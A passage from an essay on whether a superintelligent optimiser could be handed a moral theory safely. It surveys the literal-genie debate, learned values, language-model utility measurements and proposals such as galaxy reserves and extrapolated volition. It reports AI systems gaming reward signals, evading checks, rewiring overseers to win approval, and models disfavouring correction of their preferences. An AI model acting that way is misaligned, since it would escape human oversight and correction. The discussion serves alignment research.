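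In the simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. If a future scores 0.9 on each of five factors, its value is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If one factor falls to 0.05, the value drops to about 0.03, although the average of the five is still 0.73. If the five factors are chosen at random, a future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them has a value of about 0.48.

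Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth and beyond. On many moral views, it could have a grave flaw that its inhabitants wouldn't notice. If only conscious experience matters, their lives waste resources that could have supported machines in permanent bliss. But if knowledge and friendship also matter, filling the universe with those machines would lose nearly everything of value. No single theory can satisfy both views, so whichever theory the unstoppable machine enforces, someone with a serious moral view will consider the result a catastrophe.

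Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if very few futures are mostly great by its standards, and argue that most plausible views are fussy. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because people could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. Even a society that reached them all would have to use them well, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others.

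Putting an upper limit on value is only a limited help. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's share is probably so small that value still grows almost in proportion to what people do. If it applies only to humanity's contribution, a modest civilisation could come close to the maximum. But if good and bad things are scored separately before being combined, a tiny proportion of bad things could spoil the result. The remaining views subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, so a few bad things do less damage, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible for other reasons.

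The argument makes several assumptions that a critic could reject. It considers only moral views that can compare any two futures and that obey the standard axioms of expected utility. The simple model also multiplies its factors, and averaging them instead would give the flawed future above a score of 0.73, which would count as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge a startling consequence of the scale. If they are right, people should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Some readers will take that as a reason to doubt the scale.

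The argument also concerns futures in which nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to achieve the best outcome, whereas the genie works only toward the outcome its theory ranks best. With exactly the right theory, it could hit even a very small target. If the theory were slightly wrong, it would pursue a different outcome just as hard, and nobody could redirect it.

However, losing most of the possible value is different from the disaster in Danaher's argument. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* cautions that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren. Today's world with all its pain and harm removed might be worth no more than that. A genie that produced the common-sense utopia could achieve almost none of the possible value and still delight most people.

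## Whether the test applies to machines that learn their values

Danaher's argument depends on a machine that takes its instructions literally. The most capable machines of 2026 learn what people mean by words like "happy" and "harm" from the enormous amounts of text their developers train them on, rather than working from a moral theory that somebody typed in. A machine that understood "happiness" as well as people do might never mistake a universe of counters for a happy one. Critics of the literal genie raised a related objection before such machines existed.

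### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked a scenario from MIRI's FAQ in which a machine programmed to maximise human happiness finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build them a utopia. He saw a glaring inconsistency in a machine that is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet believes that benevolence might mean doing something violent to people against their will. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed bottling humanity for its own good.

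Hibbard had objected in the same way to an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that learns to recognise smiling human faces as a sign of happiness and later covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine able to take over a galaxy could surely tell a tiny picture from a real face.

Loosemore traced such scenarios to an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Once a machine built on this doctrine reaches a conclusion, it cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, whatever people tell it. He thought Muehlhauser and Helm's "literalness" was a clear statement of the doctrine. But a very capable machine would know that its abstract concepts fit the world loosely, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to cut a search short, so its conclusion may depend on where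 it stopped. It could not know this and also treat its plan as beyond question. Loosemore expected it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

Loosemore also thought the scenarios assumed a machine that stores its goals as explicit statements and calculates the expected utility of each plan. His alternative, "swarm relaxation", uses many small elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Because no single statement contains the goal, one badly worded statement can't ruin it. A plan to put people in jars would clash with most of what such a machine had learned about happiness, including that people usually like to be asked first. He pointed out that there were no working human-level machines of the logical kind, while about seven billion human minds worked by relaxation.

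Those seven billion human minds are weaker evidence than they sound. They show that minds of this kind can be intelligent, but some of these people are murderers, and none has been unstoppable.

### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

The usual reply is that Loosemore has confused what a machine understands with what it aims at. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online response to his paper, explains that Yudkowsky does not expect the machine to be certain of its conclusions or to refuse to listen to protests. He expects it to understand that its programmers now regard the goal "make humans happy" as a mistake and to pursue that goal anyway, which is again MIRI's version of literalness.

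The reply depends on a difference between beliefs and goals. A machine that knows it is fallible should check its belief that "this drug raises dopamine". But its goal, "raise dopamine", is not a claim about the world, so evidence that the machine makes mistakes gives it no reason to aim at something else. Learning that its programmers meant something different only gives it another true belief about the programmers. MIRI has compared this to people's attitude to evolution. Sex evolved to be pleasurable only because that promoted reproduction, but people who learn this do not give up contraception.

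A machine whose goal was to do what its programmers meant would take protest into account as evidence of what they meant. But the builders would have to give it that goal at the start because, as Bostrom argued, a machine will not choose to give up the goal it already has.

Loosemore found this reply incoherent. He argued that a plan that conflicts with the programmers' intentions because of a design error is a perfect example of the mistakes the machine knows it can make. If the programmers point this out and it replies "I don't care", then in his view it is not behaving intelligently. He also rejected definitions that reduce intelligence to skill at achieving goals, because he thought a definition should begin with what human minds do.

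Loosemore may be right about what "intelligent" means, but a machine that was superb at achieving its goal and did not take anyone's intentions into account could still kill people, whether or not he called it intelligent. Bostrom's argument also counts against Loosemore's prediction that the machine would redesign itself.

Loosemore's practical suggestion is more promising: add "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought this was an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to ask its programmers before acting would rewire them without asking first.

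The two men seem to have different designs in mind. In one, the machine must get an answer before it does anything, so rewiring the programmers first would break the rule. In the other, the machine maximises the programmers' approval, and rewiring them would be an effective way to get more of it. Loosemore's version is therefore safer, provided that the machine does not try to evade the check. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a machine to try to evade any rule that is not part of its goal.

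### Whether learning a goal leads to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers a different reason for hope. He points out that even the goal "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count. It also leaves open whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long and could never hold paper, or if there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Programmers could not answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

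It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips can learn that mining is worthwhile by finding that it leads to more paperclips. But if the machine corrects its final goal by some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He proposes that the machine seek coherence, adjusting its beliefs and aims until they support one another as well as possible. He argues that coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to count as a goal itself.

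Petersen then argues that coherence leads towards ethics, because a coherent plan requires some cooperation with one's later selves. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who cares about pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. Hortense is so at odds with her later self that Petersen doubts she counts as one agent.

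Software can easily copy and alter itself, so a machine may find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that shares its goal. Petersen thinks it would also find no sharp line between itself and the people who gave it the goal. It would therefore interpret "paperclips" in light of what its designers wanted, and make useful ones. It would find no sharp line between its designers and other people either, so it would end up trying to fit everyone's goals together, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

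The step from descendants to designers is the least convincing. A woman may know that her parents raised her to take over the family farm, understand why they wanted it, and still become a dentist without her life being incoherent. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. This is why Petersen relies on facts about personal identity as well as on coherence.

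He puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument has roughly six steps. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need about an 82% chance of being true to give that result. He admits that the argument does not cover goals too simple to need learning, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size.

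That exception matters for the optimiser test because the test requires a precise objective, which may remove the vagueness that would have led the machine to consider what people wanted. A machine told to maximise happiness would have to learn what happiness is, and might consult people's wider aims to find out. If it were told instead to maximise activity in hedonic hotspots, it might have nothing left to learn.

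### Learning morality from examples

Muehlhauser and Helm considered machines that learn their values. In 1982 I. J. Good, the statistician who first described an intelligence explosion, suggested giving a machine discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, and letting it work out general theories. Muehlhauser and Helm thought this unsafe for a very capable machine. It might learn the wrong principle if the training cases and test cases happened to share a misleading feature. It would also create situations so new that no past case could prepare it for them.

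They illustrate the danger with a story from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The army trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell photographs of a forest with tanks in it from photographs of the same forest without them. It succeeded, even on photographs it had not seen before, but failed on a new set that the researchers took later. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

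The story may be apocryphal. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat it as fact, but the passage they quote gives no date and names no researchers. It still clearly illustrates a possible error, and a moral version is easy to construct. Suppose a machine studies 10,000 cases of harm, and in every case the victim objects. "Avoid harming people" and "avoid objections" fit these cases equally well. Another 10,000 of the same kind would not separate the two principles, but a single case of someone robbed in her sleep would. Cases like that are common in ordinary life, but there are none in which a machine rebuilds people so that they never object to anything.

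Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that a goal must be explicit to be safe. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their chapter, which argues that human values are too complicated to specify. Their own tests show explicit goals leading to disaster. The tank story gives a reason to distrust learned goals, but not to think explicit ones are any better.

A machine that learns its values can also take its training signal too literally. Petersen describes a machine that earns a reward whenever its camera shows a big pile of paperclips, and that learns to stare at photographs. In 2016, OpenAI described a similar real case, a program it had trained to score points in a boat-racing game. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same targets, and it never finished the race. It had no moral theory to misread, but it still exploited the difference between scoring points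 and racing, which the points were meant to encourage. Petersen suggests that using several different reward signals together might make them harder to fool.

### The dispute over language models

Language models, which are trained to predict text, can discuss moral questions in ordinary words. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made part of the old problem easier than MIRI expected.

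Barnett distinguishes between a machine understanding human values, people having a function they can consult to judge reliably how good any outcome is, and a machine caring about making that function's value high. He agrees that MIRI always expected capable machines to understand human values, and that getting a machine to care was always thought hard. His claim is about the function. He reads MIRI's older writings as predicting that it would be hard to obtain, whereas anyone can now describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it is good, and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

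Barnett's evidence includes two stories. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a device called the Outcome Pump brings about whatever future its user defines. The user's mother is in a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from its centre, which the device can achieve by throwing her out. The device also makes any future in which he presses its regret button extremely unlikely, but this doesn't help him, because a flaming beam can crush him as he reaches for the button. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room when told to fill a cauldron, and called the story "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI. Barnett does not expect language models to fail dramatically at tasks like these.

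Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of wishes matters because people have to get something complicated into the machine's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into its predictions. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said MIRI did not think this prediction would be hard. Another participant suggested Barnett meant that a programmer could write a very short instruction to ask GPT what is good, instead of describing human values in full. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary.

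If Barnett is right, a programmer would not have to supply all the terabytes that Marklund and colleagues thought a safe objective might require, because some of that information might already be in the trained model. A critic in the discussion objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves anything. Others replied that a stranger on the phone lacks the context and is too slow to consult about every decision, while a language model can be part of the machine that decides.

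The remaining disagreement is about how good the answers have to be. Barnett thinks that human-level moral judgement is enough, and that demanding more is inconsistent with the standard set in MIRI's own essays. But the standard ought to depend on how the answers are used. Suppose a model gives each of a million plans a score out of ten. It correctly gives a ten to all ten excellent plans, but it also wrongly gives a ten to about 100 terrible ones, or one in every 10,000 plans scored. A person who asks about a few plans will almost never see such a mistake. An optimiser that searches all million and picks one of the top scorers at random has only about a 9% chance of choosing an excellent plan (10 out of 110).

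Language models have therefore weakened one of the four explanations for a bad result, that the programmer misstated the theory. A programmer can easily learn from a model that a slab of active brain tissue is not what anyone means by a happy person. Language models have done less to reduce the danger of maximising. Yudkowsky also considers the success of the technique behind them bad news overall, because nobody understands well what happens inside a large neural network. One commenter objected that researchers can read and change every number inside such a network. Another replied that reading the numbers is not the same as understanding them.

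### Whether language models have a utility function

The optimiser test would be hard to apply to language models if they had no stable ranking of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for such a ranking in 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models.

Researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and told it to choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order swapped, since a model might favour whichever option comes first, and recorded how often the model chose each description.

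They then assigned each outcome a utility with some random variation, described by a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better one set of numbers predicts all the choices, the closer the model comes to having a utility function.

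The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as a machine that maximises expected utility would.

This consistency is impressive but not perfect. Five hundred outcomes can form about 20.7 million sets of three, so a 1% rate would still mean about 200,000 cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility just over 60% of the time, whereas the genie would always name it.

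The contents of the rankings were more troubling, because Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. They fitted the curve U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the model's preferences about *N* lives in each country. A ten-to-one rate would result if *a* were 1 for both countries and *b* were 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life would then have a utility of 2.3, as would about ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

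A curve like this summarises the model's answers to short questions, and nobody proposed it as a moral theory. It would make a terrible one, because going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from a million to ten million, so nine lives count for as much as nine million. Extending the curve to the whole universe would tell people little about what the model would do there.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which they attribute mainly to overlapping training data. If so, consulting several models might not expose a mistake they share. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show that current models resist correction, but the same attitude in the genie would make a bad ranking hard to fix. Larger models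 were, however, more averse to gaining power by force.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census profiles. This reduced political bias, including in situations the training had not covered. Learned preferences are therefore easier to change than the genie's, at least while the model is weak enough for people to retrain it.

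### How far the measurements can be trusted

Other researchers doubt that such experiments reveal settled values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values: that the results reflect the model and not the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They concluded that the survey methods have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

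*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money six models would accept to put up with an inconvenience such as a wait, with offers from €0.10 to €1,000. Changing the language of the question had by far the largest effect. Mixtral's minimum had been between €1 and €10, but it refused every offer under €1,000 when the question was in Dutch or Chinese. Llama did the same in Chinese. Differences in the cost of living did not seem to explain the pattern. If translating the question can raise a model's price for the same wait a hundredfold, a finding that a model values one life as much as ten others may also depend on how the question was asked.

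However, wording may matter less than these results suggest. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that paraphrasing a question shifted a Llama model's preferences far less than changing the task around it did. The model compared every pair of 15 countries on six traits in five contexts, including a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. It made each comparison 20 times, which gave 63,000 answers for each wording.

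That removes one criticism of the measurements but strengthens another. If a model's ranking of countries depends on its role, such as writing a news article or posting on Reddit, it is unclear which ranking an optimiser would pursue. The model was the most context-sensitive of the open-weight models in the study, and others may vary less.

A machine may also rank outcomes without being motivated to act on the ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between the utilities that researchers measure and what models do. It cites earlier work in which models endorsed one position and acted on another. In another study it cites, models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. A machine that says it prefers an outcome, but works no harder to bring it about, is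 very different from the genie. That could change if developers train models to pursue long-term goals more consistently.

### What developers write instead of a theory

Developers write down how they want their models to behave, but not as a quantity to maximise. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 does not adopt one moral theory. It uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense and relies on the model to understand them, which would not have worked for a machine that recognised only precise definitions. It mostly favours judgement over rules, but it also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions that work like Nozick's side constraints, including one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

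OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, does not name a moral theory either. It is organised around whose instructions take priority, with OpenAI first, then businesses that build on the model, then users. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the most important rules, but users can change many of the defaults. Within those limits, the model must judge what people intend by their requests and must not adopt further goals of its own.

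Neither document would meet the genie's conditions, because each leaves hard cases to judgement and the company that wrote it expects to revise it.

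## Alternatives to handing over one fixed theory

The Golem Genie demands one complete moral theory, which it will enforce fully, everywhere and without amendment. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested alternatives that each drop at least one of these conditions. Applying the same test to them shows what people would gain and what could still go wrong.

### Sparing the Milky Way

Bostrom's compromise drops the requirement that the theory apply everywhere. The machine would make hedonium in every galaxy except the Milky Way, where people and other animals could thrive for billions of years. The hedonist would lose only about one part in a hundred billion of the possible pleasure.

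Häggström objects to judging the choice by the fraction. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He supposes that the reserve might support 10^24 thriving beings for trillions of years, while the same galaxy could otherwise support 10^45 even happier ones for about as long. For every being in the reserve, a thousand billion billion happier ones would never exist. If hedonism is true, he argues, choosing the reserve would dwarf every other immoral act in the planet's history, so he doubts Bostrom's claim that someone could choose it and still place great weight on morality.

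If pleasure adds up, Häggström is right, because a galaxy of hedonium is worth the same whether it is the only one or one of a hundred billion. Someone who cares what fraction of the total that galaxy makes up holds a different theory, in which further pleasure counts for less once there is a great deal of it. Bostrom admits that he would prefer the reserve even if it were wrong. The weight he gives to morality therefore can't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, because 10^45 lives would then outweigh any attachment to one galaxy. Häggström shares this preference and admits that he doesn't know what he would do.

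A commenter on *Superintelligence 24*, a discussion in the online reading group on Bostrom's book, thought it "profoundly uncaring" to deny people one galaxy after they had filled all the others with good. The commenter added that people would still be unsure they had got morality right, and that in an infinite universe a finite amount of extra pleasure might make no difference. Another reader replied that, by the argument from infinity, no finite act would matter. Uncertainty about morality is the better argument for reserving a galaxy, but it supports doing so as a hedge in case hedonism is false, and doesn't show that hedonism would allow it.

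### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) develop the idea of a reserve in more detail. They imagine a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow and will grant one wish. It can't do its own moral reasoning, so people may ask it to maximise expected utility but not to "do whatever is good or right". Baum and Owe suggest asking it to preserve the earth and some region around it for existing life, and to optimise the rest of the reachable cosmos for some conception of moral value. They leave open where the boundary should run, what the genie should maximise beyond it, and what should happen inside it.

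Baum and Owe begin by asking whether people should replace humanity with something better in every morally relevant respect if all humans would die as a result, a question they find difficult. They think it is wrong to favour humans merely for being human, and they concede that they can't definitively refute someone who would convert the earth as well. But each side would give up little by dividing the cosmos. The sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, which is one of at least a hundred billion galaxies. Earth's life would lose the chance to spread, but so far it has sent only five probes towards other stars.

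Baum and Owe also give two practical reasons for the division. First, a division that everyone could accept might prevent a war over what to do with the cosmos, in a world that had about 13,400 nuclear weapons. Second, the reserve is insurance. If the genie misunderstands happiness and fills space with smiley faces, life on Earth will survive, though Baum and Owe note that this insurance fails if the genie also gets the boundary wrong.

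A literal genie could find ways around that boundary. Suppose its objective is to maximise pleasure outside a sphere around the sun. It gains nothing by turning the earth into hedonium where it is, but it could carry the earth's matter across the boundary and convert it there. If the programmer forbids it to take matter out, it could persuade people to leave. "Preserve" also needs a definition. Baum and Owe allow humanity to change as long as it doesn't die out, but a hundred people in a sealed dome would satisfy that condition. The genie therefore needs further instructions about how it must treat the people inside the reserve, such as Barrington's absolute prohibitions.

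The genie might also discover better ways to optimise as it expands. Rebuilding the regions it had already filled would raise the original question again, this time about replacing the first hedonium rather than humanity. Baum and Owe suggest leaving each region as it is and using the better method further out, which would surround the earth with rings of different ages. They also describe one version that divides the cosmos into slices, one for each set of moral values, and another that spares any inhabited planets the genie comes across.

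Another commenter on *Superintelligence 24*, however, pointed out that some moral views can't coexist even in different galaxies. If one group fills its galaxy with lives of noble struggle that contain more suffering than happiness, a negative utilitarian will object wherever that galaxy is.

### Shares and trades

Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of all resources to super-beneficiaries, digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently, and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer that even a tiny share would be enormous. Shulman and Bostrom favour such a split as a hedge against moral error and as a way to respect different moral views.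 It also gives the parties a reason to cooperate, and it may be the most that is politically feasible.

The harder problem is making the split last when digital minds greatly outnumber humans and think faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will design their successors to do the same. To test whether this would be fair to the digital minds, they propose asking whether people would accept similar rules for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would surely limit births, so limiting how fast digital minds reproduce need not be discriminatory. Shulman and Bostrom compare protecting humans to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, such as white rhinos and the British royal family. The genie could enforce the split by itself,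 but then people could not change the percentages they had chosen.

People who hold different values could instead negotiate how to divide the universe's resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners care about them less than he does. Similarly, people who would be satisfied with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way could let total utilitarians have the other galaxies, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. Some groups could share the same resources, as when hedonists and people who prize wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise.

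Trade works much less well between people who always want more. Suppose hedonists and lovers of knowledge control 50 billion galaxies each, and both groups value every additional galaxy as much as the last. Unless they can find a use that suits both, one group can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it, so they have nothing to trade. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand has altruistic values, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people who always want more. Without useful trades, altruists could then expect only about a hundredth of the resources these people compete for.

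Similar values don't necessarily make trade easier. Two people who care most about worship, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Negotiation also creates opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Forethought warns that carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value, according to views that give bad things more weight than good ones. A machine that fixed everyone's share in advance would prevent such threats, but the programmer would have to guess what bargain people would have reached, and might favour whoever controlled the programming.

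### Extrapolating what people want

Muehlhauser and Helm keep the genie's universal enforcement but drop the requirement that people complete a moral theory before the deadline. They recommend value extrapolation, which aims at what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected further. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the machine works out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It then acts on the wishes that converge and do not interfere with one another.

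A machine could act on people's extrapolated desires, meaning what they would want if they knew more. Suppose a woman wants to cut down the old oak beside her house because she thinks it is rotten. The tree is sound, and she would want to keep it if she knew that, so the machine leaves it alone. Extrapolation can also include desires that people wish they had. Muehlhauser and Helm describe Anthony, a sociopath who reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes he wanted to help others, and Ryan, who stopped desiring his wife after a brain injury and wishes he still did. A machine that satisfied only people's current desires would not help either man gain the desire he wishes he had.

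Muehlhauser and Helm claim six advantages for the approach:

- It uses the values people would reach after reflection, not whatever they happen to want at the moment.
- It leaves room for moral progress, instead of freezing morality on the day someone programs the machine.
- It may remove contradictions within each person's desires.
- It may simplify those desires. Someone who could choose her own tastes might not choose to want regular doses of ice cream.
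- Simpler and more consistent values would be easier to build into a machine.
- It may bring different people's values closer together. If Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, they may come to want similar things.

The first two advantages follow from the definition, while the other four are hopes about what reflection would do. The hope for simplicity is especially doubtful. People who learn a lot about music usually end up with more preferences about it, and more complicated ones.

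Muehlhauser and Helm themselves list many unsolved questions about extrapolating human values. They do not know which method to use, or how to get a coherent set of values out of the human brain. They also do not know whose values should count, how far those values would converge, or how much harm a slightly faulty extrapolation would do. The calculation might be impossibly long. It might also hurt someone, since a machine that predicted a grieving widow's thoughts in enough detail might create a second mind that grieves. Even if programmers had the right answer, they would have to put it into the machine's goals and keep it there as the machine improved itself.

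Muehlhauser and Helm suggest starting with neuroscience to work out what people prefer. If a man plans to lose weight but keeps reaching for the biscuit tin, an economist who infers his preferences from his behaviour will find a contradiction. Neuroscientists attribute such behaviour to more than one system in the brain. One repeats whatever worked before, and another predicts the results of an action and compares them with a goal. Muehlhauser and Helm think this second system may contain a consistent utility function that habits hide. In 2004, the researchers Nielsen and Jensen treated inconsistent choices as random departures from a person's true preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm would instead use neuroscience to predict when habit will cause such departures, and discount those choices.

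This might reveal what the man with the biscuits planned to do, but brain scans can't settle whether his plans represent him better than his habits do. A cruel man might plan revenge and then spare his enemy out of a habit of kindness that he would, on reflection, be glad to have.

### Whether people's values would converge

Coherent extrapolated volition gives the machine clear instructions only if people would largely agree on what they want after reflection. Forethought thinks this is unlikely unless something outside their preferences, such as moral truth, leads them to agree.

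People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, partly because they are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and someone who wants to satisfy preferences can both support a hospital. But once a machine has cured every disease, the hedonist may want a world of uniform bliss in which hardly anyone has preferences left to satisfy.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone only ten metres. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are about 17 centimetres apart at that point, but will be about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Advanced technology may widen the gap between people's moral views by letting them redesign their own minds or consult artificial advisers with very different personalities.

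Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. They would also have to agree on how to reflect. One might trust her first intuitions, while the other might give up any intuition that conflicts with a simpler theory. If no moral facts favour one method, Forethought expects shared human preferences to be far too vague to lead everyone to the same answer.

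If Forethought is right, the result depends on how the machine handles disagreement. It could act only on wishes that nearly everyone would share. It might then prevent plagues and wars and leave the rest of the universe alone, a good outcome but well short of what the proposal's supporters hope for. Or it could combine the conflicting wishes into one plan, but then a programmer has to choose a rule for combining them. If that rule must rank populations, Arrhenius's theorems apply again.

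It would be hard to tell whether a machine had extrapolated badly. Suppose it predicts that people would want to become hedonium if they reflected for a million years, and the prediction horrifies them. The extrapolation may be wrong, or people a million years wiser may really want this, and nobody alive is wise enough to check. The proposal is supposed to let people's future selves correct their present mistakes, so it can't reject every result that shocks people now.

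Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* treats extrapolation as an account of what "right" means. On this account, people who ask what is right are asking what their own way of making decisions would recommend if they knew more and had thought further. Extrapolated volition is then itself a moral theory, and people could hand it to the machine. They would not have to know its conclusions in advance, but they would have to choose the method of extrapolation correctly, because the machine would never let them change it.

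### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

Bostrom also considers asking the machine to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to find out what that is, a proposal he calls moral rightness. This is the request that Baum and Owe's genie can't fulfil. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's notes on Bostrom's book, explains that a machine with a general command of language could work out what people mean by "morally right", then use its superior reasoning to discover which acts fit that meaning. If it found that there were no moral truths, it would follow coherent extrapolated volition instead or shut itself down.

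A machine told to do what is morally right would protect the world from bad human values. It would refuse to help people torment their enemies even if they would still want to after endless reflection, whereas a machine that followed their extrapolated wishes might help them. Telling the machine to do what is right also avoids having to choose a method of extrapolation.

The machine needs a way to recognise a moral truth. A commenter on *Superintelligence 24* observed that philosophers usually test a theory by asking whether it leads to repugnant conclusions, and that people's sense of repugnance comes from their evolutionary history. A machine without that history might not know where to start. If programmers gave it human intuitions, it might later discard them as arbitrary.

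If the true morality is hedonism, a machine told to do what is right would have to turn everyone into hedonium. Bostrom therefore considers a weaker instruction, moral permissibility. The machine first finds out which acts morality permits, then chooses the one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. Many people believe that giving away a kidney is admirable but optional. If morality leaves many choices optional in this way, the machine can avoid doing wrong and still do something that people would like.

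Hedonistic utilitarianism permits only the best available act. It would forbid sparing the Milky Way, however strongly people preferred that, because converting the galaxy would produce more pleasure. Moral permissibility therefore saves people only if the true morality is lenient enough to permit less than the best act. Bostrom's reserve would save them even under a stricter morality, but only by having the machine do something wrong.

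### Betting on several theories

Another approach is not to choose a single theory at all. The programmer could give each theory a credence, or degree of confidence, and tell the machine to maximise expected moral value, as in the earlier example of a machine unsure whether to total or average welfare:

expected value of an act = *p*₁*V*₁ + *p*₂*V*₂ + …

Here *p*₁ is the credence in the first theory and *V*₁ is the value of the act according to that theory.

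Suppose the programmer has 1% credence in hedonism and 99% in a human-centred theory, on which the thriving beings in the reserve have value and hedonium has none. With Häggström's figures and one unit of value per being, the choice about the Milky Way looks like this.

| Act | Value if hedonism is true (1%) | Value if the human-centred theory is true (99%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the Milky Way | 10^45 | 0 | 10^43 |
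| Keep the reserve | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

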